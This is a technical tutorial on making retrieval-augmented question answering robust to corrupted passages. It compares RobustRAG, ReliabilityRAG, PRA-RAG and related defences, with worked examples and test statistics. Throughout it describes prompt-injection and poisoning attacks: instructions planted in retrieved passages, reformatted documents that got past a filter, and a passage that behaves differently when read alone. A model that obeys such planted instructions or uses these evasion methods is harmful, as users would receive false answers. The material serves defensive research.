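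Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, planted one corrupted passage among the ten given to the model Mistral-7B. Without the planted passage, the model correctly answered 69% of 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Its accuracy fell to 5% when the passage contained an instruction and to 16% when it contained false statements.

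The damage also depends on where the corrupted passage appears in the prompt. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that an injected instruction cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 64% to 49% when its passage came first of ten, and to 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 77% to 49% when the passage came first and to 64% when it came last. Reordering the passages is therefore not a general solution.

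A designer who wants to limit each passage's influence has four decisions to make:

1. Isolate: which passages may the model read together?
2. Compare: how does the system recognise that two answers agree or conflict?
3. Weight: should some passages count for more than others?
4. Answer or abstain: how much support does an answer need?

### One answer per passage

RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, isolates every passage from the others by default. The model answers the question using one passage at a time, and outputs "I don't know" if that passage contains nothing relevant. A corrupted passage can therefore change only the answer based on it.

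The designer can also group neighbouring passages and get one answer per group. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer, but one bad passage corrupts its whole group. Putting all ten passages in one group is the same as ordinary retrieval.

If the question has a fixed list of options, the system can take a majority vote over the separate answers. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "1913" and "It opened in 1913" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways.

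### Counting keywords

The first method compares the informative words in the answers, such as names, nouns and numbers:

1. Discard every "I don't know" and call the number of remaining answers $n$.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords whose count is at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and ask for a final answer.

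For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$.

Take the bridge from an earlier section, which opened in 1913, and suppose that a search returns ten passages about it.

| Passages | Answer from each one alone |
|---|---|
| 6 honest | 1913 |
| 1 honest, with a typing error | 1912 |
| 2 honest, without a date | I don't know |
| 1 corrupted | 1931 |

Eight passages give an answer, so the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The system keeps the keyword "1913", which has a count of 6, and drops "1912" and "1931", which have a count of 1 each. Writing 1931 a hundred times in the corrupted passage wouldn't change this, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

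The attacker does better by writing 1912. That raises the count of "1912" to 2, which passes the threshold, so the model has to choose between 1912 and 1913 in the last step.

### How the certificate follows

The certificate covers everything the attacker could write. It starts from the nine honest passages and sorts their keywords by count. If the corrupted passage produces an answer, the threshold is 1.6 and there are three possibilities:

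- Keywords with a count of at least 1.6 always survive, because an added passage can't lower a count. Here that is "1913".
- Keywords with a count from 0.6 up to 1.6 survive only if the attacker adds to them. Here that is "1912".
- Keywords with a count below 0.6 never survive. This includes every word that no honest answer contains, such as "1931".

If the corrupted passage produces no answer, the threshold drops to 1.4 and only "1913" passes. So the last step has two possible prompts, one with "1913" alone and one with both dates. The developer runs the model on each, and if it answers 1913 both times, no single added passage can make the system answer incorrectly.

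Each extra keyword in the middle group doubles the number of prompts to check, so Xiang and colleagues count the certificate as failed when the group has more than 15 keywords. Checking also requires knowing the correct answer, so this certificate, like PatchCleanser's, can't be used to confirm the answer to a new question.

The argument works only if the threshold is higher than the number of corrupted passages. If five passages or fewer give an answer, the threshold is at most 1, and a keyword that appears only in the corrupted passage survives. The published pseudocode has no explicit check for this case, so anyone who implements the certificate should add one. With ten passages and the settings above, the threshold never exceeds 2, so these settings can protect against only one corrupted passage. Higher settings can protect against more, but they also discard more keywords from uncorrupted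 passages.

### Adding up next-word probabilities

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG's second method combines the passages while the model is writing. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, given the answer so far. The system then adds these probabilities across all passages. If the top token leads the second by more than a margin $\eta$, the system writes it. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

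A probability can't exceed 1, so each corrupted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two highest totals from the honest passages. With $r$ corrupted passages added, the system still writes the leading token if

$$A - B > \eta + r.$$

Suppose $r = 1$ and $\eta = 4$. If the lead is above 5, the system always writes the leading token. If it is above 3 but no more than 5, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the no-passage token. At 3 or below, the system always writes the no-passage token. The attacker can never insert a token of their own, so the developer can follow both branches wherever the attacker has a choice, list every possible answer and score the worst one. The list sometimes has more than a thousand answers. In some of those cases, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100, so the resulting figures are estimates and not proofs.

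A large margin $\eta$ makes the system rely more on what the model learned in training. That may be fine for the connecting words in a biography, but Mistral-7B answered only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without passages. Xiang and colleagues therefore set $\eta$ to zero for short answers.

### What RobustRAG achieved

The table shows RobustRAG's results with keyword counting on RealtimeQA. The certified figure is the share of questions that the system answers correctly no matter what an attacker writes in one added passage out of ten.

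| Model | Ordinary retrieval, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 56% | 38% |

Ordinary retrieval has a certified accuracy of zero. All three models are from 2023, and current models are much stronger, so these numbers are a poor guide to how the method would perform today. The gain from 69% to 71% could easily be chance with only 100 questions, and GPT-3.5 lost nine percentage points.

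The certified 38% is a lower bound on accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues ran real attacks on Mistral-7B defended by keyword counting, it still answered 72% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time. A better attack could do more damage, but it couldn't push accuracy below 38%.

Much of the gap between 71% and 38% arises because free-text answers are hard to vote on. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a plain majority vote with Mistral-7B had a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 71%.

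The certified accuracy also depends on what the attacker can do. It is 38% if the attacker can add a passage that displaces the lowest-ranked one, but falls to 28% if the attacker can instead alter one of the existing passages. The attacker can then remove a good answer as well as add a bad one.

RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, rather than ten times as long, because each run reads only one short passage.

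### A graph of contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, which shares some of its designers with RobustRAG, also gets a separate answer from each passage. But it uses these answers only to decide which passages to trust, and then lets the model read the trusted ones together:

1. Get an answer from each passage alone and drop the passages that produce "I don't know".
2. Compare every pair of answers with a *natural language inference* model, which estimates whether one statement supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
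3. Draw a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. Find the largest set of points with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, take the one with the higher-ranked passages.
5. Put the passages from that set in one prompt and ask for the final answer.

Suppose a search for the bridge's opening date returns five passages, listed here by search rank, and that passages 4 and 5 are corrupted.

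| Passage | Answer | Contradicts |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1913 | 4 |
| 2 | The 1910s | 4 |
| 3 | May 1913 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1931 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | October 1913 | 3, 4 |

Passage 4 contradicts all the others, so it can only form a set by itself. Passages 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no set can contain both. The two largest sets are therefore {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system picks the first because passage 3 ranks above passage 5 in the search results. If passage 5 had ranked higher, the same rule would have picked the set containing the corrupted passage, and the answer would have been October.

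This example has only 32 subsets to check. Twenty passages have about a million, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

### What the theorem requires

If the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, honest passages never contradict each other and fewer than half of the passages are corrupted, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest passages. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for a detector that does make mistakes. It assumes that at most one fifth of the $k$ passages are corrupted and that the detector's errors on different pairs are independent. With $m$ honest passages, the error rates must satisfy

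$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}.$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the rate at which the detector reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ is the rate at which it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a corrupted one. The constant $\mu$ (unrelated to RobustRAG's threshold) is below one half, $\delta$ is a small positive number and $e$ is about 2.718. Once $k$ is large enough, the chance that the selected set contains a corrupted passage then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

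To meet these conditions with 20 passages, four of them corrupted, and $\mu = 0.25$, the detector must raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. The detector that Shen and colleagues used scores 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't measure the same two error rates, but they make it doubtful that the detector meets the conditions. The theorem also guarantees little for short lists, where the evidence comes from simulations. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%, a corrupted passage rarely entered the selected set until about three of ten passages were corrupted.

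An attacker can also make the detector's errors depend on each other. If the corrupted passage leads the model to answer "1913 or 1931", the detector rarely flags a contradiction with "1913", so it tends to miss the conflict with every uncorrupted passage at once. Shen and colleagues tried this wording. The system selected the corrupted passage more often, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the correct half of the answer when it read the selected passages together.

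### Accuracy and delay

The next table gives accuracy on RealtimeQA with ten passages, one of which contains an injected instruction in the attack columns.

| Model | Method | Clean | First passage attacked | Last passage attacked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG (keywords) | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
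| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

RobustRAG lowers Mistral-7B's clean accuracy by eight points here, but raised it by two in the test by Xiang and colleagues. Differences in grading may explain this. Xiang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it, so "1912 or 1913" would pass, while Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers. RobustRAG's effect on clean accuracy is therefore uncertain, even for this one model.

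ReliabilityRAG's advantage is clearest when the model writes longer texts. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 100. It scored 81 with ordinary retrieval, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG. An attack on the last passage cut the score with ordinary retrieval to 10, but the score with ReliabilityRAG was still 79.

With Mistral-7B on one data-centre graphics processor, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The contradiction checks took about 0.03 seconds, and generating text took most of the rest. The extra delay of under half a second seems acceptable for most uses, but ten extra model calls per question could be expensive for a large search engine.

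### Sampling from long lists

Fifty passages have more than a million billion subsets, too many to check, so ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of passages, gets an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among those answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it, so the first has about 10% of the total weight and the fiftieth has about 0.06%.

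This version answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with Mistral-7B, compared with 67% for ordinary retrieval from the same 50 passages. Its accuracy under attack was 72% when the bad passage came last, 68% when it was 25th and 54% when it came first. The median time rose from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds.

The drop to 54% is not surprising, since the first passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs. It looks worse that the bad passage stayed in the selected set for 61% of questions. Shen and colleagues calculate that if corrupted passages have 10% of the weight, at least half of the 20 pairs will be clean with a probability of about 98%. But the selected set can include the bad passage even when most pairs are clean. If the model gives the right answer from a pair that contains the bad passage, that answer contradicts nothing, so the pair stays in the set.

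### Comparing the passages themselves

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need many model calls because they compare answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the passages directly. It turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and forms every group of three from eight passages. For each of the 56 groups, it measures the angles between that group's combined embedding and all the others, and finds the smallest angle that includes more than half of all groups. It selects the group for which this angle is smallest and gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

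The method depends on most groups being clean, meaning that they contain no corrupted passage. If one of the eight passages is corrupted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. If two are corrupted, only 20 groups are clean, and the condition fails. So the guarantee covers one corrupted passage but not two, even though two in eight is still a small minority.

The certificate also guarantees less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far an attacker can move the final embedding but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues report average limits under attack ranging from 48 to 134 degrees, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero.

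In tests, PRA-RAG was good at keeping out the attacker's chosen answer. One test used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with 20% of the passages poisoned. Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time with PRA-RAG, 9% with RobustRAG and 46% with ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG was slightly more accurate, at 66% compared with 62%, but took 27 seconds per question in this setup, while PRA-RAG took 6. The choice between them depends partly on whether giving the attacker's answer is worse than making an ordinary mistake, as it may well be for medical or election questions.

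### Whether to trust the search rank

Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can put a passage at any search rank, so they give every passage the same weight. Shen and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, because search engines have fought manipulation of their rankings for more than two decades, and the top position is harder to reach than the fiftieth.

How hard it is for a new page to rank highly depends on the question. Outranking the established pages on a common medical question is hard, but in a data void, where little has been published on the topic, a new page can be the best match available, as in the BBC's hot dog experiment. ReliabilityRAG's ordinary version uses rank only to break ties. The sampling version relies on rank much more, and its results are worst when the top passage is bad.

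A question-answering system can also weigh documents by the type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A false AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.27, below a clinical study with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.57.

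They tested this on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained planted false claims. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. It lowered the share of planted documents only from 0.32 to 0.28, and that share rose on two of the ten questions. Every question had at least one planted document in its top five, both before and after reranking. Since one bad passage can be enough to steer the answer when passages share a prompt, reranking can't replace isolation. Reranking also relies on honest labels. If the false post claimed to come from a government agency, it would score 0.81 and outrank the study.

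A third option is to learn from users which documents to trust. In Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, each document $i$ gets a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1. The system chooses the scores to minimise a sum with three kinds of term:

- $(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2$ for documents that support each other or come from the same source, so that their scores are similar.
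- $(\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2$ for documents that contradict each other, so that both can't have high scores.
- $(\tau_i - y_i)^2$ for documents with user feedback, where $y_i$ is near 1 for a good report and near 0 for a bad one.

The first two kinds also have weights for how certain the relation is. Suppose A and B come from the same website, C contradicts A, and users report B as unreliable, which sets B's target score to 0.1. Scores of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C make every term zero. Reporting B has therefore lowered trust in A and raised trust in C, although nobody checked either.

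Li and Chen use these scores to choose passages and also show the scores to the model. They report better retrieval and more correct answers than earlier methods, even when feedback was sparse or noisy. But for two of their three datasets, they simulated the source groups and kept true and false documents in separate groups, which makes it easier for trust to spread correctly. An attacker could also abuse the feedback. In the example, whoever publishes C could raise its score by reporting B, so the system would need to limit how much feedback it accepts from any one user.

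### Questions that need several passages

Reading each passage in isolation causes a problem when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose the question is whether the bridge opened before a nearby tunnel. One passage gives the bridge's date and another the tunnel's. The model answers "I don't know" when it reads either one alone, so RobustRAG has nothing to count. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the selected passages together at the end, but it has already dropped these two in its first step.

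Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into parts, here one about the bridge and one about the tunnel, and protecting each part separately. An error in either part can then make the whole answer wrong. If errors in the two parts are independent, a system that gets each part right 71% of the time would get both right about half the time, and a certified accuracy of 38% per part would fall to about 14% for both.

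The measured penalty is less clear than this reasoning suggests. Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require several documents. With Mistral-7B, its accuracy without an attack was 57%, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, but it fell further on Natural Questions, from 67% to 48%. Perhaps the models already knew some of the answers, or one passage was often enough. Under attack, Mistral-7B with RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 24% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 9% on Natural Questions. One possible explanation is that fewer honest passages produced an answer, which would lower the keyword threshold.

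Reading passages together also makes the system vulnerable again to passages that behave differently when read alone. Shen and colleagues describe one that contains an instruction to give the correct answer if the passage is the only document and a false one otherwise. Such a passage would pass ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check, and its instruction to answer falsely would then take effect in the final prompt, where other passages are present. RobustRAG's keyword method doesn't have this weakness, because its final prompt contains no passages.

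A reasonable compromise is to isolate the passages for simple factual questions, where the vote works well, and to read passages together only when they come from sources the developer has already checked. For open web search, splitting the question seems safer than joint reading, though it will leave more questions unanswered.

### When to decline

None of these methods protects against a data void, where reliable pages don't answer the question. Suppose nine retrieved passages are irrelevant and the tenth is false. RobustRAG then has only one answer to count. It lowers its threshold when there are few answers so that it doesn't filter out every keyword, but this is also when an attacker is most likely to be the only source. Here the threshold is 0.2, so the false keyword survives. ReliabilityRAG drops the nine irrelevant passages, which leaves the false passage as the largest consistent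 set.

A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if more than $r$ independent origins support it, where $r$ is the corruption budget. This requires grouping copies and pages with a common owner first, since all the methods above count passages. The system would then respond in one of three ways:

- If one answer has enough support, give it.
- If two conflicting answers have enough support, report the disagreement and name the sources on each side.
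- If no answer has enough support, decline, or say that only one source makes the claim.

The system should apply this rule in ordinary code outside the language model, because a model given an empty list of keywords may guess.

Protecting the system against one corrupted source makes it decline to answer more often. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the passages retrieved for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word. If those passages were spread at random over the questions, with ten passages retrieved for each, about 22% of questions would have fewer than two supporting passages and about half would have fewer than three. In real searches, supporting passages are spread less evenly and some will be copies, so a system designed to tolerate one corrupted origin would probably decline more than a fifth of these questions.

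## Testing the defence and deciding whether it is good enough

A system that declines a fifth of its questions may still be better than one that any single page can mislead, but choosing between them takes measurements of both. An acceptance test has six steps:

1. State the corruption budget and why it is plausible.
2. Measure clean accuracy.
3. Corrupt each source in turn and record the worst result.
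4. Attack the system with full knowledge of its defence.
5. Compute a certificate if the design allows one.
6. Measure delay, cost and how often the system abstains.

The developer should write down an acceptable result for each step before running it, because it is easy to justify a disappointing result afterwards.

A budget needs a description of what the attacker can reach. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence for retrieval systems, assumes an attacker who can add passages to the document collection, for example through wiki edits, but can't touch the model, the user's question or the prompt. It offers at most partial protection against attackers who use the retriever's internal calculations. The number of corrupted sources should also be justified by how hard it would be for the attacker to control one more.

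The definition of a successful attack also affects the results. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that removes suspiciously similar groups of retrieved documents. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right phrase, and an attack counts as successful if the answer contains the attacker's phrase. In one test with GPT-5, 99% of answers contained the right phrase and 13% contained the attacker's, so at least 12% contained both. Somebody has to read such answers to find out what a user would conclude. The paper also reports that the defence removed 0 to 10% of honest documents by mistake.

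Delay varies even more between methods. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports delays of less than 25 milliseconds for ordinary retrievers, about 215 for a model trained in advance to judge evidence, and over 800 for methods that reason about the evidence while the user waits. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller, faster model for the stage where a system answers from each passage separately.

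### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed attack is designed without this defence in mind. Passing a test against it may only mean that the defence detects some feature of that attack, which the next attacker can leave out. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this in their own system, which screens documents when they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and then has three models from different companies vote on the answer. The table shows how often attackers got the answer they wanted, with five poisoned documents planted per question.

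| Question set | Attack | No defence | Three layers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker changed only the formatting of the documents and kept the false text. All 500 documents then passed the first layer, which had provided nearly all the protection against the fixed attack. The other two layers made results worse on Natural Questions. The false documents resembled each other, so the trust ranking put them above the genuine ones. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the lowest-ranked document, which was often the genuine one.

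Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence gives no measurable protection against the adaptive attack. That is slightly too harsh, because an attacker facing an undefended system would use the fixed attack, which works better there. If the attacker always picks the better of the two attacks, the defence cuts the success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. That is still little protection for up to six times as many model calls, and a more determined attacker might succeed more than 62% of the time on Natural Questions.

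Other re-evaluations had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success against most had originally been reported as near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences. The paper suggests relying on signals that are hard to manipulate, such as a document's origin or disagreement between models. Disagreement looks doubtful as a signal when all the models read the same documents. In *TriShieldRAG*, the models' agreement was highest, at 0.96, when all five retrieved documents were false and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

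In a useful adaptive test, people other than the defence's designers have the code and can attack the defence repeatedly. The report should state how much time and computation they used, since a result from one afternoon of testing is weaker evidence than one from a month.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

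$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994,$$

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. With a hundred independent attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

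The trials must also be independent. If the testers attack 30 questions ten times each, and all ten attempts on a question tend to turn out the same way, they have little more than 30 independent trials and can only claim an attack success rate below about 10%. *RAG-Stress* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their repeats, when calculating margins of error. Small samples are also unreliable. In a pilot with ten questions, Mohanty and colleagues got attack success rates of 40%, 40% and 70% from identical inputs.

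The bound covers only the kind of attack the testers tried. They could have run the fixed attack on *TriShieldRAG* a thousand more times without learning anything about the reformatted documents.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including ones nobody has thought of. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that this ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) replies in effect that users expect more from a certificate than it gives. A wrong answer can receive a certificate, for example when ten voters copy one false page, and so can an input an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker search for weak points, so only trusted people should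 see them.

Both positions seem right. The proof holds, but only under assumptions that the developer has to check separately.

The assumption that at most one source is corrupt may be wrong. If each of ten sources has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, more than one will be corrupt about 1.6% of the time. A certificate for one corrupted source doesn't apply in those cases.

A common origin makes this failure more likely. If all ten sources also receive updates from one company, and those updates have a 2% chance of being corrupt, the budget fails about 3.6% of the time. In more than half of those cases, all ten fail together.

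The proof may also rely on components that don't work as assumed. Many certificates for image classifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited rounding errors to change certified answers, with success rates of up to 15% on a neural network. The remedy is arithmetic that tracks the possible rounding error. In a retrieval system, the equivalent weak component might be the software that decides which pages share an owner.

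*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote among a panel of models is robust if more than half of the models are individually robust and give the same answer. The developer still has to show that each of those models is robust.

### A worked decision

The best attack found gives an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and the certificate gives a lower limit. The invented example below shows how much the choice between them can matter.

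| | Clean | Best attack found | Certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old system | 80% | 30% | None |
| New system | 77% | 68% | 38% |

Let $a$ be the share of questions that someone attacks. The old system is right on $80 - 50a$ per cent of all questions and the new one on $77 - 9a$ per cent. The new system is better if

$$77 - 9a > 80 - 50a, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{3}{41} \approx 7.3\%.$$

A developer who trusts only the certificate replaces 68 with 38. The new system then scores $77 - 39a$, and the break-even point rises to 3/11, or about 27%.

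But that comparison is unfair to the new system, because it uses the new system's guaranteed accuracy but the old system's accuracy under one particular attack. The old system has no guarantee, so its guaranteed accuracy is zero. Comparing guarantees gives $77 - 39a > 80 - 80a$, which happens to bring the break-even point back to 7.3%. The 27% figure is right only if attackers never find a better attack on the old system but do find the worst possible attack on the new one.

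The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If a wrong answer on an attacked question does five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls from 7.3% to about 1.6%. The break-even point is also sensitive to the loss of clean accuracy. With all wrong answers weighted equally, it is 2.6% if the new system's true clean accuracy is 79%, and 11.6% if it is 75%. Measuring a difference of a few percentage points precisely takes thousands of questions, or somewhat fewer if both systems answer the same ones.

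The attack rate is the hardest number to estimate because attackers choose their targets. It may be close to zero for questions about the boiling point of water and far above 7% for "best hair transplant clinic". A developer could therefore use the new system only for questions whose answers somebody would profit from corrupting.

### When the minority is right

A defence that prevents any single source from changing the answer also prevents a single source from correcting it. Suppose nine pages give an old figure and the tenth reports that the statistics office revised it this morning. A defence designed to withstand one corrupted source rejects the tenth page just as it would reject a lie. It would also reject the account of the only witness to a rare event, or of an expert outnumbered by nine people who repeat a common mistake.

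How much this reduces accuracy depends on how often the right answer is among those available. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from each of three language models. The majority was right on 78.4% of questions, and at least one of the 16 answers was right on 87.7%, so the right answer was present in 43% of the cases the majority got wrong. A perfect rule for overriding the majority would raise accuracy by about nine percentage points. A rule that made the same corrections but also overturned 12% of the correct majority votes would lose that entire gain.

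The gap can look larger with many different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, the best single model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen models guessing at random on four-option questions would include the right answer almost 99% of the time, so the last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The vote did score lower than the best model, but a developer needs anchor questions to find that model. Mohanty and colleagues saw the same problem when their panel was under attack. On several questions, the two smaller models outvoted the strongest one, which had given the right answer or pointed out the contradiction.

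For sensors, the solution may be to use different rules for different actions. Suppose three independent sensors each miss an obstacle 10% of the time and each report one that isn't there 1% of the time.

| The car slows down if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least two sensors report an obstacle | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | 0.1% | 3.0% |

If the car slows down after a report from any sensor, it will still respond when only one sensor is correct. But anyone who controls one sensor can then slow the car at will, so this rule suits only actions that are safe and cause little disruption when taken by mistake.

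Question-answering systems can keep a dissenting source without letting it decide the answer. If that source is newer, first-hand or has a good record on anchor questions, that would be a reason to search again or ask a person. The acceptance test should include questions on which only one source is right, such as those whose answers were recently corrected, because ordinary test sets contain too few of them to show the harm from overruling a correct source.

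### Measuring abstention

If neither side has enough support, the system can decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes this using coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can lower its risk by answering only easy questions, so a fair comparison sets both systems to the same coverage.

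A common way to combine the two numbers is the scoring in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $c$ instead of 1, answering is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a mistake loses $c$ points, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 50% for $c = 1$, or above 80% for $c = 4$. If $c = 0$, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about scoring rules that treat mistakes and abstentions alike.

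Suppose the new system in the invented example declines 20 of 100 clean questions, 12 of which it would have got wrong. It then gives 69 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so its risk falls from 23% to about 14%. Its score rises only from 54 to 58 if $c = 1$, but from −15 to 25 if $c = 4$.

Letting a system abstain has had mixed results. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), one method was 5.1 points less accurate on a difficult class of questions than on stable ones, and allowing it to abstain reduced the gap to 1.5 points. Another method's gap fell only from 10.6 to 8.5 points, even though it answered just 39–44% of the difficult questions. Two language models answered every question, although the prompt let them skip. Telling a model which sources conflict may not help either, since Schuster and colleagues found that naming the sources barely changed how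 readily most models abstained.

A separate program that decides whether to show the model's answer seems more promising than a prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that such a program raised coverage and lowered risk for Qwen3-14B on one set of trivia questions, but doesn't claim the same reliability on other datasets.

If a system can abstain when its sources disagree, an attacker who can't insert a false answer may still create enough disagreement to stop the system from giving the true one. The test should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, with and without an attack.

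### Showing the disagreement

An abstention is more useful if it includes a reason. When *EvidentialRAG* (2026) abstains, it prompts the model to avoid a definite answer and state what further evidence would settle the question.

Showing users several answers might let them judge for themselves. In the user study *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people who saw ten answers to the same prompt compared them. One participant expected to trust the system less if the answers disagreed, but also thought that varied answers showed how capable the model was. Another took similar answers as a sign of reliability, which would be a mistake if they all came from one false page. These are individual comments, and there is much less evidence on whether showing disagreement improves people's decisions. A developer who plans to rely on showing several answers should measure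 how often users end up with the right one.

### After release

An acceptance test covers the sources and attacks that existed when the developer ran it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) base *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, both conducted by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They list six things to monitor in a deployed system: whether it still works as intended, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, its security, its legal compliance and its wider effects. They found no trusted standards for this monitoring, so developers mostly have to choose their own measures.

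For a system that combines sources, the most useful ones are probably these:

- accuracy on anchor questions mixed in with real ones
- the share of answers that depend on a single origin
- the abstention rate for each topic
- delay and cost per question
- complaints from users and from sources that the system outvoted

Agreement between sources or models is a poor sign that the defence is working, because it can rise when an attack succeeds completely. A change in the abstention rate is often easier to interpret. If the rate has been 20% and reaches 26% in the next 1,000 similar questions, the rise is almost five standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The cause could still be an attack or a change in the news, so someone has to look at the questions.

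Systems that search the web need more than one test run per question. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources even when the answers read alike. Testers can repeat a sample of queries and record how much the sources overlap to see whether the evidence behind an answer is stable.

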